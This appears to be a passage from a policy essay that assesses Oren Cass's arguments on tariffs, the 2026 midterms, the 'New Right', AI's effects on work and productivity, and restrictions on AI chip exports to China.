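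Another group of Federal Reserve economists found that by February 2026 tariffs could explain all of the excess inflation in core goods since January 2025, according to Reason's *Without Tariffs, Inflation Would Have Dropped to Pre-Pandemic Levels During 2025* (2026). Goods are only part of what people buy, so the effect on overall prices could still be moderate. The government also collected only about half the official tariff rate, because of exemptions, shipping delays and evasion. Cass is right that prices rose less than many forecasters feared, but he understates the increase when he calls it very small.

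### What happened to the workers?

Cass's third source should be a bigger problem for his argument. In *What Is a Tariff Shock?*, Barnichon and Singh (2025) studied 150 years of tariff changes to find out what usually follows them. Ordinary correlations can mislead, since governments may raise tariffs because the economy is already weak. They got around this by noticing that Democrats and Republicans used to react to the same conditions in opposite ways. With unemployment at about 10 percent in the 1890s, Democrats cut tariffs in 1894 and Republicans raised them again in 1897. Over many such episodes, the direction of the change was close to random.

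Barnichon and Singh found that higher tariffs lower inflation, which is why Cass cites their work, but also raise unemployment. *What Can History Tell Us About Tariff Shocks?* (2026), a shorter version of their study, associates each extra point of tariff with about 0.6 points less inflation. They suggest that tariffs create uncertainty and push down stock prices, so people spend less and the weaker economy keeps prices low. They add that American factories now use more imported parts than they did a century ago, so a tariff today is more likely to raise inflation than the historical record implies.

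In a later paper, *The Macroeconomic Effects of Tariffs*, the same two economists, den Besten and Barnichon, worked with two colleagues to extend the record back to 1840. They found that after a tariff increase imports drop sharply, exports then fall too, and manufacturing activity falls persistently. A tariff that shrinks manufacturing defeats Cass's main purpose. The Boston study also gives cause for concern, because the industries most exposed to the 2025 tariffs became more productive by cutting hours while output stayed about the same, and workers' share of the income in those industries fell.

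Cass told Bateman in February 2026 that the country's problems come from trends of 30 or 40 years, which no president can fix in one year or even four. That's a reasonable defense of a policy meant to rebuild industries, and the studies of 2025 can't refute it. But his argument for not yet judging tariffs by jobs would also make it too early to claim success on prices. He cites Richard Nixon's 10 percent tariff of 1971 as a precedent, but it offers him little support, because Barnichon and Singh record that it raised the average rate by only about 1 percentage point and lasted a year.

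### Newsletters, newspapers and the citizenship statement

Cass makes most of these arguments in his own outlets. He wrote a newsletter called *Understanding America*, and in January 2025 American Compass started a magazine, *Commonplace*, which published more than 200 pieces in its first year. The magazine moved to Substack in August 2025 and absorbed *Understanding America*. Cass now publishes his regular commentary in the magazine's newsletter, *The Real Economy*, and he also writes columns for the *Financial Times* and the *New York Times*.

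In June 2026, at American Compass's second gala, Cass moved beyond economics by announcing a project called Reclaiming American Citizenship. Its founding statement, American Compass's *A Project for the People*, describes citizenship as a set of mutual duties that gives people "a place, a purpose, and a say". The statement broadens Cass's earlier complaint about consumption, arguing that elites in business and government dropped their obligations to everyone else and that ordinary Americans let themselves become "mere consumers".

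The statement has fewer concrete proposals than the handbook. It would require all students to take vocational education, whereas in 2018 Cass had wanted a separate track for those not headed to college. A universal requirement avoids the objection that schools would steer poor children into the lesser path. American Compass would also spread research money more evenly across public universities and support struggling places even where this "fails on some measures of return on investment". The statement doesn't explain how much return the country should give up, or how voters could tell a worthwhile sacrifice from a waste of money.

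Some Republicans took up the theme quickly. On June 24, Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri held a hearing with "Reclaiming American Citizenship" in its title (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, *Senator Schmitt Chairs Hearing on Protecting American Citizenship*, 2026). Chris Griswold, the policy director of American Compass, gave testimony adapted largely from the statement (Griswold, 2026). But Schmitt already had an interest in the subject, since the hearing was the fourth in a series on citizenship.

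### Explaining the midterm defeat

In the November 6 newsletter, Cass denied that tariffs had lost Republicans the election. He argued that the main disruption from tariffs came in 2025, while Trump's popularity collapsed in 2026, after the war with Iran had pushed up gas prices. He also noted that tariffs were not among the five issues voters were asked to rate in the national exit poll. Voters were asked whether tariffs had hurt the economy, and 96 percent of Democrats but only 28 percent of Republicans said they had. Cass called this result purely partisan, but more than a quarter of the president's own party is a lot of people, and he left out independents, who often decide elections.

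Cass was more interested in corruption, which ranked as voters' top issue in the exit poll, ahead of the cost of living. Asked which party would handle it better, 37 percent chose the Democrats, 30 percent the Republicans and 32 percent neither. He concluded that voters were fed up with the whole elite, not only Trump. He called the Iran war a "disastrous choice" and counted it as a kind of corruption because, in his view, leaders had put themselves and their friends ahead of the public.

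Tanner Greer, another Republican writer, blamed his own side more directly. In *Voters see corruption for what it is. Do Republicans?*, Greer (2026) argued that people had elected a populist and then watched millionaires and billionaires enrich themselves. He complained that Vance's list of the party's four problems, which included Iran and affordability, left out graft. The poll is consistent with both accounts. A third of voters trusted neither party, which supports Cass, but the question was about who would clean up corruption, not who had caused it. Cass's reading is also gentler on the administration, which employs many of his friends.

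### Does the New Right exist?

Five days later Cass published his *New York Times* essay. He treats Trumpism as "transitional" and accuses the Reaganites of a "near-religious faith that unfettered markets help everyone prosper". His New Right would strengthen unions, limit immigration, keep tariffs and regulate pornography. It would also cut the deficit and protect Social Security, "even if that means tax increases".

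Ponnuru objected to both portraits. Cass describes Reaganites as people who don't care about deficits, want a supply of "exploitable workers" and would rather tolerate online obscenity than act against it, and few conservatives would recognize themselves in that description. Cass himself had told Bateman that Reagan raised taxes five times and used protectionist measures against Japan, so the Reaganites he describes are not much like Reagan. Ponnuru also asked whether anyone could claim "with a straight face" that Republicans had become more fiscally responsible or tougher on vice under Trump.

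Martin Longman, a progressive writer, quoted that question with approval and came to a similar conclusion. In *If Only the "New Right" Actually Existed*, Longman (2026) liked much of what Cass described and saw an overlap with Democrats on unions, public investment and vocational education, but he couldn't find the elected Republicans who would vote for it.

Cass can fairly reply that he was describing what should come after Trump. But then he is comparing his own side's plans with the other side's record, which favors his side. His faction does have people in government, including Rubio, Vance and dozens of officials from his network. The administration they have served delivered the tariffs, but Cass now faults its party on deficits, war and corruption.

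The name "New Right" is also disputed. Two weeks after the essay, the economics blogger Noah Smith used it in *Why the New Right is failing* (2026) for a movement that grew out of the alt-right and treats Christianity as a marker of tribal identity. Smith thinks this movement has already captured the Republican base. If he's right, Cass will have to win the party from people who use the same name but want something quite different. Longman hopes somebody will run on Cass's version in the 2028 Republican primaries.

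## How artificial intelligence entered Cass's work

In 2018, Cass argued that machines had not destroyed America's factory jobs. He thought he had answered the question, but artificial intelligence led him to return to it, reluctantly, in two essays for his newsletter. In the first he calls o1 OpenAI's latest model, and in the second he calls o3 new. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and o3 that December, so the essays date from that fall and winter.

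### "Deeply underwhelmed"

The first essay began with an email asking Cass to comment on a tariff plan that an AI model had written. In the opening, which American Compass reprinted, he calls the plan mind-numbingly complex. It required exact measurements of market distortions for every industry and country. The model also suggested adjusting the tariffs for shipping costs, so that Chinese citizens would see the policy as fair and resent it less. Cass replied that a tariff hurts Chinese exporters however carefully somebody calculates it, and that Beijing would still have good reason to retaliate.

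Cass then looked at how OpenAI advertised o1 and found that the company mostly praised the model's science, coding and math. He thought this was "cool" but did not think skill at math and code amounted to political judgment. He accused people who expect machines to replace human judgment of not understanding what judgment is.

The two skills do differ, since anyone with the training can check a proof, but a forecast of Beijing's reaction can't be checked until Beijing reacts. Still, one bad answer from a 2024 model is weak evidence about later models. Human experts make the same mistake, and Cass has complained for years that economists do.

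In the second essay, *Is It Interesting to Say That AI Isn't That Interesting?*, Cass warned readers that AI was outside his expertise and that his thoughts were still developing. He was "deeply underwhelmed", according to the opening on American Compass's site, but he granted that o3 was approaching the best humans on some tasks in math, science and programming.

Cass argued that AI is a general purpose technology, one that spreads into most industries and changes them over decades, as electricity and the computer did. People discover the best uses of such a technology slowly, and moving it from the laboratory into ordinary businesses takes years. When the gains from one run out, another has to take over or the economy stagnates. He therefore expected AI to keep progress going at about its usual speed.

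Cass puts AI in the same class as electricity, which is a higher opinion of it than "underwhelmed" suggests. But the history of electricity is a poor guide to a machine that makes discoveries itself. When Cass wrote that computers had let mathematicians make whole new classes of discoveries and hoped AI would do the same, he was thinking of a tool that mathematicians would use.

Cass's colleague Abigail Ball, now American Compass's executive director, disagreed with him in a reply titled "Here's Why Oren Is Wrong About AI". The notes to a podcast episode, *What the AI Debate Gets Wrong with Colin Kahl*, list it. In the episode, Cass and Kahl, an undersecretary of defense under Joe Biden, discussed whether "winning" a technology race with China was a sensible goal.

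Cass was also skeptical about AI in schools. In American Compass' *Is Our Children Learning?*, written after American reading scores fell again, he described an OpenAI workshop where the economist Tyler Cowen called AI "the greatest education innovation ever". Cass didn't doubt that Cowen could learn a lot from a chatbot, but he thought that struggling students lack engagement, confidence and a relationship with a teacher, and that a more powerful model doesn't supply these. He added that 30 years of spending on classroom technology seemed to have achieved nothing. That record is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether an AI tutor would fail too, because the older software could not hold a conversation with a student.

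### Two Cheers for Automation

On September 24, 2025, American Compass published *For Whom the Machine Toils*, a collection of essays on technology and work. In its overview, the organization claims that worker power and industrial power can reinforce each other. By worker power it means workers' ability to influence pay, conditions and the use of new technology. In its view, workers with this power push companies to invest in better equipment, which makes higher pay possible.

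Cass wrote the collection's main economic essay, *Two Cheers for Automation*, which American Compass published. He asks readers to imagine a "Worker Augmentation Module" that halves the time needed to make a widget. If the module is a robotic arm, people call it automation and fear for half the jobs, but if it is a training exercise, they call it better skills and expect the factory to double its output. Both have the same effect on output per worker, so a factory that made 10,000 widgets a day with two shifts can now make 10,000 with one or 20,000 with two.

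Demand and the owners' plans determine which of these happens, and bargaining determines who gets the gains. Cass takes his historical example from Carl Benedikt Frey, whose forecast about automation he had mocked in 2018. Early textile machines required less strength, so mill owners hired children, who came to make up half the workforce. Owners did not turn to steam power and larger machines run by adults until Parliament regulated labor. In this example, regulation led employers to choose different technology, which left workers better off.

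Cass thought AI had so far changed almost nothing. Productivity in mid-2025 was exactly where the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in early 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had said that if computers surpassed human abilities, the economy should start growing by 10 percent a year. Cass conceded that technology might threaten workers in such an economy, but almost nobody expected one. Cowen, who is optimistic about AI, expected it to add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth. Raising productivity growth from 1.5 to 1.8 percent a year would shorten the time it takes output per worker to double from 47 years to 39.

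He also calculated that if AI caused a real upheaval, letting half of today's workers produce everything the country now makes within 25 years, productivity would grow by only 2.8 percent a year.

The calculation is correct, but an average doesn't show how badly some workers could be hurt. Productivity could grow by 2.8 percent while nurses notice little and copywriters lose their profession in three years. Cass ought to be alert to this, because he has spent his career arguing that Chinese imports made the country richer on average but ruined particular towns.

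He is more persuasive on why whole jobs rarely disappear at once. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and a machine usually takes over only some of them. Somebody still has to unload a self-driving truck and stock the shelves. Cass imagines a driver who spends part of the day overseeing a fleet from a control center and the rest unloading trucks nearby, earns more and gets home for dinner. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What Robot Trucks Tells About the Future of AI and Jobs*, agrees that real workplaces are full of bottlenecks and urges extreme skepticism toward forecasts that ignore them. But as Cass's own arithmetic from 2018 implies, if one person can oversee a fleet, the country needs fewer drivers unless freight grows as fast as the amount each driver can handle.

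### Should government ever slow AI down?

The collection also includes a discussion that Cass led with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Matt Sigelman, who heads the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group; and Chris Griswold of American Compass. In the transcript from American Compass, Cass asks whether AI companies should tilt their products toward helping workers instead of replacing them, and what role worker power should play. He also draws a comparison with trade, where some economists now say that globalization should have come more gradually. If AI spreads very fast and displaces many people, he asks, "would it ever be a good idea to use regulation to slow that?"

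Clark wanted better data first. He thought programmers could probably move into other work or become more productive with AI, but he was less sure about copywriters. Good data would let society decide whether to slow or speed up adoption in particular professions. He worried most that rules on adoption would get tangled up with other rules and become very hard to remove, as he thought had happened with nuclear power.

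Sigelman was more firmly opposed. He said that AI automates tasks rather than jobs, and that employers decide what to do with the time saved. He also said that if the United States slowed down, foreign companies would gain an advantage and American workers would suffer. China had launched its DeepSeek model not long after ChatGPT.

Griswold did not answer directly. He rejected the idea of letting the economy change and then compensating the losers, because compensation ignores the dignity people get from work. Later he said the country could not stop technological change and should not try, but could decide how it affects the public.

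Cass moved on without giving his own answer. Clark's company sells AI, so he has an interest in avoiding limits on it, but he was the guest most willing to imagine a case for intervention. He expected a fairly normal economy if a dollar spent on AI brings in $5 and still takes plenty of human effort. If it brings in $100 with almost no people involved, he thought the government might want to tax automation or subsidize displaced workers. Cass could have pressed Sigelman on China, because a country worried about foreign rivals could make the same argument against nearly any labor rule, including those on overtime pay and factory safety, and Cass does not accept it there.

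### Can workers steer the technology?

Griswold's foreword, also published by American Compass, cites the economist David Ricardo as a precedent for the group's view. Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery could not reduce employment, but he changed his mind two years later. If new machines quadruple the output of stockings while demand only doubles, some stocking makers lose their jobs. Ricardo had assumed that employers would use the money they saved to hire these workers for other work, but he came to see that employers could keep their profits without doing so. Cass thinks many American companies now behave this way, and he cites bank and telephone executives who boast to investors about shrinking their workforces.

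His remedies are mostly the ones he already favored, including limits on trade and immigration, public support for investment, subsidies for employers who train beginners, and stronger worker organizations. He argues that when companies can't look abroad for cheap labor, they have to make their existing workers more productive.

The evidence that worker power raises both investment and pay is mixed. Marty Manley, a former union organizer and federal labor official, recommends worker seats on company boards in his essay for American Compass. Germany and most of Scandinavia have had such seats for years, and Manley reports that they increase investment but do not raise pay or output. He adds that unions represent fewer than 6 percent of private-sector workers. Sectoral bargaining, which Cass supports, would at least let a company agree to limits on AI without losing business to rivals that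 haven't agreed to them.

Some economists doubt that anyone should try to steer AI toward helping workers. In *Do We Want Less Automation?*, published in *Science* in 2023, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued that a tool which automates one person's task can make another person more capable. Manley's essay illustrates how hard the effects are to predict. After cash machines arrived, banks opened more branches, and the number of American tellers doubled to about 600,000 between 1970 and 2010. Then people began banking on their phones, and by 2024 only about 347,000 full-time tellers remained. An official who in 2005 classified banking technology as good for tellers would have been wrong within a decade or so.

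This objection is strong against a government office that picks which AI products to encourage. It is weaker against Cass, who mostly wants to change the bargaining between workers and employers and let them choose the tools. But he also hopes that developers will build different products once workers have more power, and Clark said that AI companies have little control over where their systems end up in the economy. Clark sees the systems as general platforms that customers adapt however they like. He still thought it might be worth asking companies how far they can favor helping workers over replacing them, though he noted that people who expect very fast progress might doubt that this would work for long.

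The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, makes a similar diagnosis from the left. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argued there in 2024 that technology, including AI, threatens workers because their bargaining position is weak. The institute campaigns for higher legal minimums, whereas in 2018 Cass wanted to let workers and employers bargain their way out of federal rules. He has since moved toward the institute's position. In *Two Cheers for Automation* he writes that employment regulation can rule out business strategies that depend on exploitable workers.

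### Keeping chips from China

Cass's AI lobbying has concentrated on export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. This follows from his view on trade that some industries matter more than others to a country's future and security, and AI chips are an obvious example. In the 2026 Bateman and Cass interview, he criticized a remark attributed to Michael Boskin, an adviser to the first President Bush, that computer chips and potato chips are no different.

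Cass signed FDD Action's *Coalition Letter in Support of Outbound Investment Restrictions to China* (2025), which asked Congress to restrict American investment in China. He also signed a letter, publicized by the advocacy group ARI, that called for chipmakers to serve American AI labs first. In a paper subtitled *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, his organization, American Compass, proposed banning all sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It also called for more enforcement funding, technology to verify each chip's location, and secure channels for reporting violations. The paper argues that China acquires foreign technology, learns to make it, drives competitors out with subsidies and then uses its dominance as a weapon, as it did with solar panels.

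On January 13, 2026, the Trump administration formally made it possible to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, with officials reviewing each application on its merits instead of presuming to refuse it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Cass testified against the change the next day before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), from the committee's Democrats, lists the other witnesses as former deputy national security advisers to Trump and Biden.

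Cass opened by saying his main message was that computing power is essential to the economy and the military and that America should deny it to its adversaries. He then admitted that he had copied this word for word from the administration's own AI Action Plan. He argued that a country's total computing power increasingly determines what it can do, and said analysts put America's advantage at about five to one. Nvidia had repeatedly said it was sold out, so every chip sent to China was one an American customer could not have. He blamed the reversal on business executives, particularly Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and asked Congress to take over.

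Cass's strongest point is about scarcity, because a company that can sell all its chips at home hardly needs the Chinese market. His case is weaker on what a ban would achieve over time. American Compass itself says China will try to replace American chips whatever the United States does, so a ban would mainly delay China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that controls on chips and other hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI.

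The value of the extra time depends on how soon AI takes effect, and Cass's two positions are in tension. He told workers that AI's full effects would take decades, and he told Congress that selling chips now would be an error "of world-historical proportions". He can partly reconcile them, because an army or an intelligence agency may adopt a technology much faster than a hospital does. But he also told Congress that computing power drives economic strength, and a lead of one chip generation is worth less if businesses need decades to use it.

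The committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Cass had endorsed, by 42 to 2 a week after he testified. The wide margin suggests most members already agreed with him. The bill would write the existing limits on the most advanced chips into law and allow sales of other advanced chips only if they neither help China's military nor reduce American supply. It is less strict than the total ban American Compass wants.

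On August 27, 2026, Griswold signed a letter for American Compass, alongside the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm. The letter, reproduced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), asked House leaders to keep AI OVERWATCH and two other bills in the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027. The Chip Security Act would require technology that verifies a chip's location, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt the same limits on chipmaking equipment. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that all three were already attached to the Senate's version. The letter cites reports that China trained its Kimi K3 model on restricted Nvidia chips, partly in China. If those reports are correct, restricted chips are getting past the existing ban, which strengthens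 the case for tracking chips and weakens the case that a wider ban would work without tracking.

In early May, YouGov also surveyed 1,000 registered voters for American Compass (2026). After reading arguments on both sides, 58 percent wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33 percent would allow sales of only older chips, and 9 percent would allow sales of the best ones. Yet two-thirds wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation at his coming summit with Xi Jinping, and only half thought winning the AI race was at least somewhat important. Among people who wanted a total ban, 44 percent chose the argument that AI would be dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian government, while fewer than a fifth chose the argument Cass had stressed to Congress, about keeping the biggest possible lead.

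American Compass later published another survey, *Why the AI Pessimism?* According to its subtitle, Americans "fear worse jobs". This is awkward for Cass, who had told Americans a year earlier that blaming technology for bad jobs was a mistake.

### The early view at the end of 2026

In 2024 Cass wondered whether AI was a bigger leap than the computer or MATLAB, a program for technical calculations, and answered "Maybe, sure, I don't know". AI has since become far better at mathematics than he had reason to expect. By late 2026 it had proved major theorems that had been open for decades, which MATLAB never did by itself. The proofs weaken his claim that AI continues business as usual, at least in mathematics, because machines now make some of the discoveries. They don't weaken his point about political judgment, because a model that can prove a hard theorem may still misjudge how Beijing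 will respond to a tariff.

AI's progress in programming is a bigger problem for Cass. In *Two Cheers for Automation* he cited a study by the research group METR, which found that AI tended to make programmers less productive. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks include planning, writing and testing, so AI is taking over work that Cass had relied on people to keep. He also noted that software employment was less than 2 percent below its 2022 peak. That small overall drop could still be a large one for people looking for their first job, and Cass mentioned a Stanford paper suggesting that companies were hiring fewer beginners.

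So far, productivity figures broadly match Cass's prediction of impressive machines and ordinary growth. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is below the 2.8 percent in his example of an economy that needs half as many workers after 25 years, and far below the 10 percent growth in Nadella's test.

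But people on both sides would expect slow growth at this stage. Companies have had only months to use the latest models, and even someone who thinks AI will transform work by 2030 would not expect much from the 2026 statistics. In 2018 Cass listed heavy investment in equipment among the signs that machines were making workers obsolete. Manley's essay compares American investment in AI with the building of the railroads, so the heavy investment has now appeared, although much of it has gone into building AI itself and not yet into replacing workers.
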